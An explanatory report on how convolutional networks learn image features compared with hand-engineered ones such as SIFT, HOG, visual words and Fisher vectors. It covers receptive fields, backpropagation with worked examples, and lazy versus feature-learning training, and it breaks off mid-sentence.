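# Learned and hand-engineered image features, and what visualising the layers of a convolutional network shows

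## What are features, layers and convolutional networks?

In computer vision, a feature is a quantity that a program computes from an image and uses for a later decision. Examples are the strength of a vertical edge at one place in a photograph and the share of the photograph's pixels that are green. Until about 2012, most image recognition systems used features that experts had designed, and learned from examples only the last step, which turned the features into an answer. Deep convolutional networks learn the features too, in several successive stages, and researchers have made pictures of what the parts of each stage respond to. The pictures seem to show edges in the early stages and whole objects in the late ones. They are the best-known evidence that these networks assemble objects out of simpler parts, and the strength of that evidence depends a lot on how the networks work and how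 people make the pictures.

Convolutional networks dominated computer vision from roughly 2012 to 2020, and another kind of network, the transformer, took over in 2021, according to *Image Classification with CNNs*, a lecture from a Stanford course (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025). Most of the classic layer visualisations come from the convolutional period.

### Why raw pixels are a poor basis for a decision

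A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. A colour image 800 pixels wide and 600 high holds 800 × 600 × 3 integers between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. The simplest way to choose a category for the image is to multiply each number by a weight and add up the results, using a separate set of weights for each category. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026) works through a toy image of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, plus a constant of 1.1, so the cat score is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1 = −96.8. The weights for "dog" give 437.9, the highest score of any category, so the program labels the image "dog". This program is a linear classifier. In general, a classifier is the part of a system that turns numbers into a category, and training it means adjusting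 its weights until its outputs fit a set of labelled examples.

Each weight applies to a fixed position in the image, so if the camera moves a little, the cat's ear lands on pixels whose weights suited the wall behind it. Nearly every number in the grid changes, although the cat is the same. Changes in light and pose cause similar problems. Li and colleagues also show a problem with comparing images by adding up the differences between their pixels. They take one portrait and make three altered copies: one with part of the picture covered, one shifted by a single pixel and one tinted. All three copies come out equally far from the original, so this measure is not much use for recognising people.

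So designers put a step between the pixels and the classifier. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) call this step a feature extractor, and describe its output as an internal representation in which the classifier can detect patterns. From here on, a representation means the full set of feature values that one stage of a system computes for an input. A colour histogram, for example, counts how many pixels fall into each range of colours. Moving an object within the frame leaves the counts almost unchanged, but the histogram discards shape, so a green car and a patch of lawn may get much the same counts. A good representation has to stay nearly the same under changes that don't matter for the decision while still reflecting those that do, and it is hard to specify in advance which changes matter.

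### Three ways to divide the work

LeCun and Ranzato's *Deep Learning Tutorial* (2013) contrasts three designs according to which parts of the system a person sets by hand and which are learned from data.

What they call the traditional model goes back to the late 1950s. Their example is the perceptron, an early learning machine built at Cornell University, which computed

y = sign( Σ W<sub>i</sub> F<sub>i</sub>(X) + b )

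Here X is the image, each F<sub>i</sub> is a feature with a fixed formula, and training sets only the weights W<sub>i</sub> and the constant b. The F<sub>i</sub> have to deal with everything difficult about vision, and LeCun and Ranzato say that designing them takes experts a lot of effort.

Between about 2006 and 2012, mainstream object recognition systems added a middle stage. Their low-level features were still fixed formulas such as SIFT and HOG, which summarise the directions of edges in small patches of an image. The systems then built mid-level features on top of these, learned from a collection of images without using their labels. One common method, k-means, groups similar patch descriptions into clusters, and the system can then describe an image by the clusters its patches fall into. Because the method uses no labels, the clusters reflect which patches commonly occur, not which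 ones help to tell a cat from a dog.

Deep learning trains every stage. As LeCun (2016) put it, "the entire machine is trainable". End-to-end training adjusts all the stages together, using a single measure of error at the output.

| Design | Low-level features | Mid-level features | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Fixed by a person | No separate stage | Trained with labels |
| Mainstream object recognition, 2006–2012 | Fixed by a person (SIFT, HOG) | Fitted without labels (k-means, sparse coding) | Trained with labels |
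| Deep learning | Trained | Trained, with further high-level features above | Trained with labels |

For images, LeCun and Ranzato describe the trained stages as a progression from pixel to edge, texton (a small element of texture), motif, part and object. The slide that introduces this trained hierarchy shows feature pictures by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, so such pictures were used from early on to support the design. The table simplifies the history, since according to the tutorial, convolutional networks trained directly on pixels were already recognising handwriting in the late 1980s.

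### One convolutional layer, step by step

A neural network could connect every pixel to every element of its first stage, but it would need too many weights. For an image of 200 by 200 pixels and 400,000 elements, LeCun and Ranzato count 16 billion. If each element connects only to its own 10-by-10 patch, the count falls to 40 million. If the elements also share weights, so that the stage applies the same ten sets of 100 weights across the whole image, it needs only 1,000.

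Such a shared set of weights is a filter. The layer places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight lying on top of it, adds up the products, and moves on to the next patch. This operation is convolution. With W for the filter and X for the image, the response at row i and column j is

A<sub>ij</sub> = Σ<sub>k,l</sub> W<sub>kl</sub> X<sub>i+k, j+l</sub>

Two simpler operations usually follow. The rectified linear function (ReLU), relu(x) = max(x, 0), replaces every negative response with zero. Max pooling then divides the grid of responses into small windows and keeps only the largest value in each.

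Take a patch of a grey image with a bright vertical stripe on a dark background, and a 3-by-3 filter for vertical edges:

```
patch (6 x 6)                   filter (3 x 3)

10  10  90  90  10  10          -1   0   1
10  10  90  90  10  10          -1   0   1
10  10  90  90  10  10          -1   0   1
10  10  90  90  10  10
10  10  90  90  10  10
10  10  90  90  10  10

responses (4 x 4)          after ReLU (4 x 4)      after pooling (2 x 2)

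240  240  -240  -240       240  240    0    0      240    0
240  240  -240  -240       240  240    0    0      240    0
240  240  -240  -240       240  240    0    0
240  240  -240  -240       240  240    0    0
```

In the top left corner, the filter covers two dark columns and one bright one. The left column contributes −(10 + 10 + 10) = −30, the middle column contributes 0, and the right column contributes 90 + 90 + 90 = 270, for a total of 240. On a patch of uniform brightness, the left and right columns would cancel to give zero. At the stripe's other side, the image goes from bright to dark, so the responses are negative and ReLU sets them to zero. The resulting feature detects only dark-to-bright edges, and a network needs another filter with the signs reversed to detect bright-to-dark edges. Pooling in 2-by-2 windows reduces the sixteen responses to four.

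If the stripe moves one column to the left, twelve of the 36 pixels change but the pooled grid stays the same. If it moves one column to the right instead, the pooled rows become 240, 240. Pooling therefore cancels the effect of some small shifts but not others. With convolution, when the whole input shifts, the grid of responses shifts with it and is otherwise unchanged. The weights for an edge therefore work anywhere in the image, unlike those of the linear classifier on raw pixels.

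Training, rather than a person, sets those nine numbers, along with a constant that the layer adds to each sum. A layer has many filters, and each filter extends through all the grids the layer receives. In an example by Li and colleagues, a filter on a 32-by-32 colour image measures 5 × 5 × 3, so each response is a sum of 75 products plus the constant, and the filter produces a 28-by-28 grid of responses. Six such filters produce six grids. A filter in the next layer then measures 5 × 5 × 6, and its weights can combine, say, a vertical edge from one grid with a horizontal edge from another into a feature for corners. A deep network repeats this process over many layers.

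A channel, or feature map, is the grid of responses that one filter gives across all positions. A unit is one computing element of a network. Every position in a channel uses the same weights, so researchers who ask what "a unit" in a convolutional layer responds to normally mean the whole channel. In this report, "unit" has the same meaning unless the discussion concerns a single position.

Hand-engineered features also use these operations. LeCun and Ranzato point out that the 2006–2012 systems were somewhat similar to convolutional networks. SIFT filters for oriented edges, applies a nonlinear step and pools the results, and the mid-level stage repeats the sequence. The main difference was how the filter values were set.

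### How much of the image a unit can respond to

Much of what researchers know about learned features comes from networks trained on ImageNet. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) describes ImageNet as a database of over 14 million hand-labelled images in more than 20,000 categories, 1,000 of which were used in a yearly recognition contest. The contest's standard measure was top-5 error, the share of test images whose true label is not among a system's five most confident guesses. Allowing several guesses is fair because each image has only one label even when it shows several things, as *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains.

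The best-known pictures of what layers respond to come from a convolutional network that Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained on the contest's 1.3 million training images for *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. The network takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels. It has five convolutional layers, then two fully connected layers, in which every element connects to every element in the layer below, and a final layer that gives a probability for each category. Some layers rescale the responses across channels after pooling to even out differences in contrast.

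A unit's receptive field is the region of the input image that can affect its response at one position. The term comes from neurophysiology. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, trace it to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who suggested, before convolutional networks existed, that the visual cortex detects local features first and then combines them step by step into more complex patterns.

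Receptive fields grow from layer to layer, and the growth is easy to calculate. A filter k wide covers k neighbouring positions in the layer below. One of those positions already has a receptive field of r<sub>old</sub> pixels. Each of the other k − 1 adds only the distance between neighbours, measured in pixels of the original image. That distance, the step, is the product of all the earlier strides, where a stride is the number of places a filter or pooling window moves at a time. So

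r<sub>new</sub> = r<sub>old</sub> + (k − 1) × step

starting from r = 1 and step = 1 at the image itself. Two layers of 2-by-2 filters with stride 1 give 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, accordingly counts nine input elements, 3 by 3, for the same case.

Zeiler and Fergus spell out the window sizes and strides for their first layer. *Spatial Pyramid Pooling in Deep Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition* (2014), whose authors rebuilt the network, lists them for the rest:

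| Stage | Width k | Stride | Step before the stage | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 6 × 1 = 7 |
| Pooling 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 + 2 × 2 = 11 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 11 + 4 × 4 = 27 |
| Pooling 2 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 27 + 2 × 8 = 43 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 43 + 2 × 16 = 75 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 75 + 2 × 16 = 107 |
| Convolution 5 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 107 + 2 × 16 = 139 |

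*Faster R-CNN* (2015), which describes a system for locating objects, provides an independent check on the last figure. It puts one more 3-by-3 layer on top of the same five and gives the new layer's receptive field as 171 pixels, which is 139 + 2 × 16.

A first-layer unit covers a window of 7 by 7 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, so it cannot learn to respond to a dog that fills the frame. A fifth-layer unit's window is 139 pixels wide, about 62% of the image's width, which is enough to fit a face or a smallish object. This growth depends only on the filter sizes and strides, and would be the same in a network with random weights. Some of the progression from small patterns to large ones is therefore built into the architecture. Training determines which patterns within its window a unit responds to.

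The receptive field is also only an outer limit. Pixels near the centre have more paths through the network to the unit than pixels at the rim, and so carry more weight (Araujo, Norris and Sim, *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2019). According to *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), influence falls off from the centre roughly along a bell curve, and only a fraction of the field has a real effect. Le and Borji, however, use "effective receptive field" for the entire region. In later networks, the outer limit hardly constrains the last layers. Araujo and colleagues calculate receptive fields of 483 pixels for ResNet-50 (2015) and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet-v2 (2016), both wider than a 224-pixel image.

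## How did hand-engineered features describe an image?

SIFT and HOG summarise the edge directions in each of many small cells, so the exact position of an edge has little effect on the result. David Lowe designed SIFT for matching the same object across different photographs, and Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs designed HOG for finding people. Most steps in both methods cancel a particular change that the camera, lighting or viewpoint can introduce.

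### SIFT

*Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (Lowe, 2004) describes SIFT, which first searches an image for places worth describing, called keypoints. SIFT blurs the image by increasing amounts and subtracts each blurred copy from the next. In the resulting differences, a point becomes a candidate if its value is higher than those of all 26 neighbours, or lower than all of them. Eight of these neighbours are at the same level of blur and nine are at each of the two adjacent levels. The level of blur gives the keypoint a scale. If the camera moves back and the object looks smaller, the same point should turn up at a lower level of blur, and SIFT then describes a smaller region, which makes the description invariant to scale. SIFT also discards faint candidates and those along straight edges, where a little noise can move the point a long way. In Lowe's example image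 of 233 by 189 pixels, 536 of 832 candidates remain.

The next step deals with rotation. At each point of the blurred image L, SIFT computes two differences,

d<sub>x</sub> = L(x+1, y) − L(x−1, y) and d<sub>y</sub> = L(x, y+1) − L(x, y−1)

which together form the gradient. Its magnitude is √(d<sub>x</sub>² + d<sub>y</sub>²), and its direction is the angle whose tangent is d<sub>y</sub>/d<sub>x</sub>. A histogram with 36 bins collects the directions around the keypoint, and the highest peak becomes the keypoint's orientation. SIFT measures all later positions and directions relative to this orientation, so turning the photograph leaves the description nearly unchanged.

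SIFT computes the description from a 16 by 16 grid of gradients around the keypoint. It divides the grid into a 4 by 4 array of cells and, in each cell, adds up the gradient magnitudes in eight direction bins. This gives a descriptor of 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. A gradient can move by up to four sample positions and still count towards the same bin, so the descriptor tolerates the small shifts that a new viewpoint causes. SIFT also splits the contribution of a gradient near a boundary between neighbouring bins, so the numbers change smoothly.

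Lowe took the idea of allowing gradients to shift in position from a model of complex cells, which are neurons in the visual cortex that respond to an edge of one orientation anywhere within a small region. He cites experiments in which Edelman, Intrator and Poggio tested recognition of computer-modelled objects rotated in depth by 20 degrees. Accuracy was 35% when gradients were compared at exact positions and 94% with the complex-cell model.

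The last steps reduce the effect of lighting on the descriptor. At the left side of the stripe in the earlier worked example, d<sub>x</sub> is 90 − 10 = 80. Adding 20 to every pixel gives 110 − 30, which is still 80, so a uniform change in brightness has no effect. Doubling every pixel value doubles d<sub>x</sub> to 160, along with all 128 numbers in the descriptor. SIFT cancels this change in contrast by scaling the descriptor to a length of 1. It then caps each number at 0.2 and rescales the descriptor to a length of 1, because uneven lighting and camera saturation tend to alter the magnitudes of gradients more than their directions.

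Lowe fixed the formula in advance, using experiments to choose several of these settings. In one test, he tilted flat surfaces by 50 degrees, added noise and looked for each keypoint's match among 40,000 others. The 4-by-4 grid with eight directions did best, and finer descriptors could do worse because they were more sensitive to distortion.

### HOG

Histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) describe a whole window on a regular grid, without using keypoints. Dalal and Triggs (2005), in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection*, use a window 64 pixels wide and 128 high. They compute the gradient at every pixel without blurring the image first. In a colour image, they use the channel with the strongest gradient at each pixel. As in SIFT, taking differences removes any uniform change in brightness.

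The program then divides the window into cells of 8 by 8 pixels and adds up the gradient magnitudes in nine direction bins per cell. A contour can therefore shift by a few pixels, as it does when a person moves an arm slightly, without much effect on the numbers. Next, the program groups the cells into blocks of 2 by 2 and normalises the 36 numbers of each block together, which reduces the effect of local contrast, for example when half of a person stands in shade. Blocks overlap by half, so there are 7 positions across and 15 down:

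7 × 15 blocks × 4 cells × 9 directions = 3,780 numbers

A cell away from the border belongs to four blocks, so it appears four times in the output, each time normalised with a different set of neighbouring cells. Dalal and Triggs varied each stage and found that fine gradients, fine direction bins, fairly coarse cells and good normalisation in overlapping blocks all mattered.

None of these steps cancels rotation or a change of scale. The invariances a designer wants depend on the task. Pedestrians are usually upright, so the direction of an edge relative to the vertical helps to detect them. A detector can handle differences in size by applying the same window to rescaled copies of the image.

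### From local descriptors to a whole image

According to Lowe, an image of 500 by 500 pixels yields about 2,000 SIFT keypoints, but the number varies with the content, and most classifiers need a list of fixed length. In *Visual Categorization with Bags of Keypoints* (2004), Csurka, Dance and colleagues borrowed a solution from text classification, where a program can sort documents by counting words and ignoring their order.

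Images have no ready-made words, so Csurka and colleagues made a vocabulary by clustering descriptors. They extracted about 640,000 descriptors from 1,776 photographs in seven categories and ran k-means on samples of them. K-means starts with k provisional centres, then repeatedly assigns each descriptor to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its descriptors. The final centres are the visual words, and 1,000 of them gave a good balance of accuracy and speed. For a new image, the program assigns each descriptor to its nearest word and counts how often each word occurs. The resulting histogram, called a bag of visual words, has 1,000 numbers however many descriptors the image contains.

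The counts stay much the same when an object moves within the frame, and a partly hidden object can still contribute some of its usual words. But an image with its patches shuffled would have the same histogram. Lazebnik, Schmid and Ponce, in *Beyond Bags of Features* (2006), restored some of the layout with a spatial pyramid. They counted words over the whole image, then in each quarter, then in each cell of a 4 × 4 grid. With 200 words, these 21 regions give 21 × 200 = 4,200 numbers. They also replaced keypoints with a regular grid of overlapping patches, so that smooth regions such as sky and calm water would be counted too.

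Their method compares two images by taking the smaller of the two counts for each word in each region and adding these up. It weights the sum for the whole image by 1/4, the sum for the quarters by 1/4 and the sum for the sixteenths by 1/2. Suppose a word occurs twice in each image. In the first image, both occurrences are in one sixteenth at the lower left. In the second, one is in that sixteenth and the other is at the upper right. The sums are 2, 1 and 1, so the word adds 2/4 + 1/4 + 1/2 = 1.25 to the similarity. If both occurrences had been in that sixteenth in the second image too, the word would have added 2.

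On photographs of fifteen kinds of scene, the pyramid raised accuracy from 72.2% to 81.1%, while doubling the vocabulary without a pyramid raised it only to 74.8%. The gain was smaller on a collection in which people and bicycles appeared in many poses and sizes, where accuracy for people rose from 79.5% to 82.3%. The pyramid makes the description less invariant to position, and it helps most when objects and surfaces tend to appear in the same part of the frame from one image to the next.

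The last component is the classifier, usually a support vector machine. The linear version chooses weights that leave as wide a gap as possible between the training examples of two categories. A kernel classifier instead compares a new image with selected training images, using a similarity measure like the one above, and adds up their weighted votes. It can draw more complicated boundaries between categories, but it takes much more computation to train on large collections. *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector* (Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues, 2013) reports that this computation grows with between the square and the cube of the number of images, which is a serious problem for a collection of a million images.

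### What Fisher vectors added

Assigning a descriptor to its nearest word discards everything else about it, including how far it lies from that word and in which direction. Perronnin, Sánchez and Mensink (2010), in *Improving the Fisher Kernel for Large-Scale Image Classification*, used an encoding that goes beyond counts. It replaces each word with a bell-shaped distribution, a Gaussian, which has a mean μ<sub>k</sub> and a spread σ<sub>k</sub> in every dimension, as well as a weight w<sub>k</sub> for how common it is. A descriptor x<sub>t</sub> can belong partly to several Gaussians, and γ<sub>t</sub>(k) is its share in the k-th. For each Gaussian, the Fisher vector records two sums over all the descriptors in the image:

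first order: (1/√w<sub>k</sub>) Σ<sub>t</sub> γ<sub>t</sub>(k) (x<sub>t</sub> − μ<sub>k</sub>)/σ<sub>k</sub>

second order: (1/√(2w<sub>k</sub>)) Σ<sub>t</sub> γ<sub>t</sub>(k) [(x<sub>t</sub> − μ<sub>k</sub>)²/σ<sub>k</sub>² − 1]

In a simple example, each descriptor is a single number and the Gaussian has mean 5 and standard deviation 2. Image A has descriptors 3 and 7, image B has 5 and 5, and image C has 7 and 7, all belonging fully to this Gaussian. A bag of words records a count of 2 for each image. Without their constant factors, the first-order sums for A, B and C are 0, 0 and 2, which separates C from the others. The second-order sums are 0, −2 and 0, which separates B from A.

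Sánchez and colleagues show that the bag of words is a special case of this encoding that keeps only the part for the weights w<sub>k</sub>. With D numbers per descriptor and K Gaussians, the full vector has (2D + 1)K numbers, so 200 Gaussians over 128-number descriptors would give 51,400. The full encoding needs a smaller vocabulary and performs well with linear classifiers, which take much less computation to train on large collections. The vectors take up a lot of storage because most of their entries are nonzero, but Sánchez and colleagues could compress them at least 32-fold with little loss of accuracy.

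### How the pipeline compares with a convolutional layer

LeCun, in *Learning Hierarchies of Invariant Visual Features* (2009), describes both SIFT with a spatial pyramid and HOG as the same sequence: a filter bank (a set of filters), a nonlinearity, spatial pooling and a classifier. The difference d<sub>x</sub> in SIFT, for example, is a filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1, which is one row of the vertical-edge filter in the earlier example. Sorting gradients by direction is nonlinear because each gradient counts only towards the bins nearest its direction. Adding up the magnitudes in a cell is pooling.

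Visual words follow the same sequence, though it is harder to see. The squared distance between a descriptor x and a centre c is |x|² − 2x·c + |c|². The first term is the same for every centre, so the nearest centre has the largest value of x·c − |c|²/2. This is a weighted sum of the descriptor's entries plus a constant, which is what a convolutional filter computes at one position. Giving the nearest word a 1 and all the others a 0 is the nonlinearity, and counting the words in each region of the pyramid is the pooling.

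| Operation | SIFT | Visual words and pyramid | Convolutional stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter bank | Brightness differences | Weighted sum for each centre | Weighted sum for each filter |
| Nonlinearity | Sorting by direction, capping at 0.2 | 1 for the nearest word, 0 for the rest | ReLU |
| Pooling | Sums over 4-by-4 groups of gradients | Counts over the image, quarters and sixteenths | Maximum over small windows |
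| Source of the weights | A person's formula | k-means, without labels | Training with labels |

The match is incomplete because SIFT searches for keypoints and corrects for rotation, while an ordinary convolutional layer does neither. The method of Lazebnik and colleagues also skips the search, using a regular grid instead.

Some of LeCun's experiments suggest that the operations applied to filter responses account for much of a system's performance. He built a one-stage system with 96 filters learned without labels and tested it on Caltech-101, a set of pictures in 101 object categories. Taking the absolute value of the filter responses before pooling raised accuracy from 16% to 51%. Adding contrast normalisation raised it to 58%, about the same as a similar system with 96 fixed edge-like filters.

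In *Deep Fisher Kernels*, Sydorov, Sakurada and Lampert extend the comparison to Fisher vectors by writing the whole pipeline as alternating linear and nonlinear steps. They see the main difference from a convolutional network in the middle of the pipeline, where the network fits its filters to the task, while the standard Fisher pipeline uses Gaussians fitted beforehand. *Deep Fisher Networks for Large-Scale Image Classification* (2013) takes the analogy further by stacking Fisher vector encodings in layers.

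### What design by hand could and could not supply

With a designed feature, the designer knows some of the invariances before seeing any test images. Simple algebra shows that a uniform change in contrast leaves a SIFT descriptor unchanged, whereas a network has to learn any invariance that its architecture does not provide. Fixed features also need few labelled examples, because only the classifier has to be trained. With 30 training images per category on Caltech-101, Lazebnik and colleagues reached 64.6% accuracy, against 26% for a convolutional network that LeCun trained on labels alone. Rectification and contrast normalisation, however, brought such a network up to 60%. Fixed features also required little computation. In 2004, Lowe's system could find a toy train and a toy frog, both partly hidden in a cluttered scene, in less than 0.3 seconds on an ordinary desktop processor.

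Hand design worked well for edges because edges vary in only a few ways, mainly in position, direction, scale and contrast. Parts of objects vary in far more. Even if each of SIFT's 16 cells held one clear direction out of eight, there would be 8<sup>16</sup>, or about 281 trillion, possible patches. Nobody can go through them and write a formula for each one that helps to identify a bicycle or a beaver. As LeCun wrote in his slides, "We can't build the second layer features by hand!" Scattering networks are a partial exception because they apply fixed wavelet filters in several successive layers, but their later layers are not designed to detect wheels or faces.

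Clustering did not fill this gap. Csurka and colleagues warn that their visual words need not have a repeatable meaning such as "eyes" or "car wheels". K-means placed the cluster centres without labels, although they used labels to choose between finished vocabularies. When Lazebnik and colleagues added another label-free step, which summarised the 200 word counts as 60 "topics", accuracy on the scene photographs fell from 72.2% to 63.3%. Part of that drop may have occurred because the classifier in this test trained on only half of the images.

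Lowe saw learned features as a direction for future work, especially for broad categories whose members look very different. He expected systems to eventually combine designed and learned features, depending on how much training data each category had.

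## What changes when the features are trained together with the classifier?

To train the features as well as the classifier, a program has to calculate how much each weight in every layer contributed to a mistake at the output. Backpropagation calculates this, and a network with a single filter is enough to show how it works.

### One step of backpropagation

Suppose an image has only two pixels, each either dark (0) or bright (1). The network should output 1 for the dark-to-bright image (0, 1) and 0 for the bright-to-dark image (1, 0). It has one filter with weights w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub>, then ReLU, then a classifier with a single weight v:

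h = relu(w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub>) and y = v × h

Training starts with w<sub>1</sub> = w<sub>2</sub> = 0.5 and v = 1. This filter measures average brightness, so h and y are 0.5 for both images. The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is ½(y − t)² for each image, where t is the target. The total loss is 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25.

Backpropagation starts at the output and works backwards, one layer at a time. For each weight, it computes a gradient, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. (The image gradients in SIFT and HOG are differences in brightness, which is a separate use of the word.)

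| Quantity | Image (0, 1), target 1 | Image (1, 0), target 0 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error at the output, y − t | −0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Gradient for v, (y − t) × h | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Error at the filter's response, (y − t) × v | −0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Gradient for w<sub>1</sub>, that error × x<sub>1</sub> | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient for w<sub>2</sub>, that error × x<sub>2</sub> | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

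Training then subtracts from each weight its gradient multiplied by a small number, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.4, w<sub>1</sub> falls to 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3, w<sub>2</sub> rises to 0.7, and v stays at 1. The outputs are now 0.7 and 0.3, and the loss has dropped from 0.25 to 0.09.

If we add a third image, (1, 1), with a target of 0, fitting all three exactly requires a positive w<sub>2</sub> and a negative w<sub>1</sub> at least as large in size. The resulting filter detects dark-to-bright edges, like the one in the earlier stripe example, but here its weights come from fitting the labels.

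If the filter stays at (0.5, 0.5), training uses the gradient for v but not those for w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub>. The gradient for v is zero, so training stops at a loss of 0.25. A more powerful classifier would not help, because both images have the same feature value. Someone would have to notice that the feature does not distinguish the two kinds of image and rewrite its formula.

The same procedure works in real networks. A convolutional layer applies each filter at many positions, so backpropagation sums the filter's gradients over all of them. Positions where ReLU has set the response to zero add nothing to the sum, because a small change to the filter leaves the response there at zero. In a deeper network, the error at one layer's responses is used to compute the error at the layer below. LeCun and Ranzato write this as a short loop that runs from the last layer to the first,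 multiplying the error by each layer's weights and by the slope of its nonlinearity.

Training the features together with the classifier allows any operation in the chain that is continuous and has a slope almost everywhere. Assigning a descriptor to its nearest visual word fails this condition, because the result jumps between 0 and 1. The partial memberships in a Fisher vector change smoothly, so an error can pass back through them.

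### From the neocognitron to the 2012 network

Layered networks for vision are older than end-to-end training. Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron, published in 1980, alternated layers that detect patterns with layers that tolerate small shifts, following Hubel and Wiesel's account of the visual cortex. It learned its patterns without labels and without passing errors back from the output.

Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs combined a similar architecture with backpropagation. Their 1988 reader for handwritten zip codes still used filters designed by hand. In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) trained a single network to handle every step from the size-normalised image of a digit to its classification. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy believes this was the earliest real-world use of a network trained end to end with backpropagation.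 The network had about 1,000 units and used a dataset of 7,291 images, each 16 by 16 pixels, according to his *Deep Neural Nets*.

By the late 1990s, most computer vision researchers had lost interest in neural networks. Many thought that gradient descent, which repeats steps like the one above, would get stuck at poor settings that no small change could improve. This later turned out to be rarely a problem in large networks. Interest revived around 2006, when several groups began to train networks one layer at a time without labels. Each layer learned to reconstruct the activity of the layer below it. The researchers then added a classifier and either trained only that or used backpropagation to adjust the whole network. LeCun and Ranzato recommended training only the classifier when very few labelled examples were available. However, pretraining without labels turned out to be necessary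 only for small datasets, and by 2013 most practical systems for speech and images started from random weights and used labels throughout.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) gave the best-known demonstration on large images in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their network, now usually called AlexNet, had five convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, with 60 million weights in total. They trained it on 1.3 million labelled images from ImageNet, about 180 times as many as in the zip code dataset. Each image contained 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, compared with 256 for a digit.

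Training took five to six days on two graphics processors, chips that carry out many multiplications at once. Each had 3 gigabytes of memory, which was one of the main limits on the size of the network.

Even with this much data, the network had about 46 weights for every image, so it could overfit, meaning it could fit accidents of the training set that don't hold for new images. Krizhevsky and colleagues used two main methods to reduce overfitting. First, they trained on random 224-by-224 patches cut from 256-by-256 images, and on the patches' mirror images. By their count this enlarged the training set by a factor of 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048, although the copies were very similar to one another. Second, they used dropout, which sets each unit's response to zero with probability 0.5 each time a training image passes through, so that no unit can depend on a particular other unit being active.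 At test time all the units operate, with their outputs halved to compensate. They applied dropout to the first two fully connected layers and found substantial overfitting without it, but dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps.

### Why training every weight may leave the features unchanged

A network can fit its training data without learning new features, even when all its weights are free to change. For example, the two-pixel network's output can be changed to y = 1000 × (h − 0.5), where 0.5 is the starting response and v stays at 1. With a small enough learning rate, gradient descent then fits both images with w<sub>1</sub> = 0.5 and w<sub>2</sub> = 0.501. The dark-to-bright image gives 1000 × 0.001 = 1 and the other gives 0, both correct, but the filter still measures little more than average brightness.

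Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call this lazy training. If the weights w stay very close to their starting values w<sub>0</sub>, a straight-line approximation describes the network's output well:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w<sub>0</sub>, x) + ∇<sub>w</sub>f(w<sub>0</sub>, x) · (w − w<sub>0</sub>)

The gradient ∇<sub>w</sub>f(w<sub>0</sub>, x) is a list with one number per weight. It depends on the image x and the starting weights w<sub>0</sub>, but not on anything learned in training. The network is therefore a linear classifier on these fixed features, with weights w − w<sub>0</sub>. It is also equivalent to a kernel classifier that compares two images using the neural tangent kernel, which multiplies their lists entry by entry and adds up the products.

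Lazy training occurs when the output has a large multiplier, as in the example, or when the starting weights are large. Under standard random initialisation, it also occurs as all the layers become extremely wide. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) contrasts lazy training with a "rich" or feature-learning regime, usually associated with small starting weights, in which the kernel changes during training. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) measures feature learning by the relative change in the kernel. In the lazy regime, this change is proportional to 1/(α√n), where α is the output multiplier and n is the width of the layers, so making the layers four times as wide halves the change.

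Chizat and colleagues tested whether lazy training could explain the success of convolutional networks. They trained VGG-11, which has 11 layers of weights, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. As they increased the multiplier from 1 to 10 million, accuracy fell and then levelled off. In a second experiment with wider networks, the ordinary version reached 89.7% on test images and the lazy version 61.7%. The lazy network did worse than a classifier on fixed, designed scattering features, which had reached 82.3%, even though training could adjust all the network's weights.

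The comparison makes lazy networks look weaker than they are, because this one was also hard to train and reached only 61.0% accuracy on its own training images. Chizat and colleagues cite another lazy convolutional network, with a specially designed architecture, that reached 77.4%, much closer to the designed features but still well below the ordinary network.

According to *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning* (2020), convolutional networks do better when they learn features, while fully connected networks trained by gradient descent tend to do better in the lazy regime, where features are usually said to stay nearly fixed. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues, however, that one can define features that evolve even in this regime.

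### Which directions a layer comes to amplify

When a network does learn features, its first-layer weights turn towards the directions in the input that carry information about the labels, as *Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets* (2020) found for a simple class of data. A direction here is a pattern of changes to the input, such as brightening all the pixels around the eyes. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed a general formula for these directions, and *Science* published a later version of the work in 2024. For a layer with weight matrix W, they propose that

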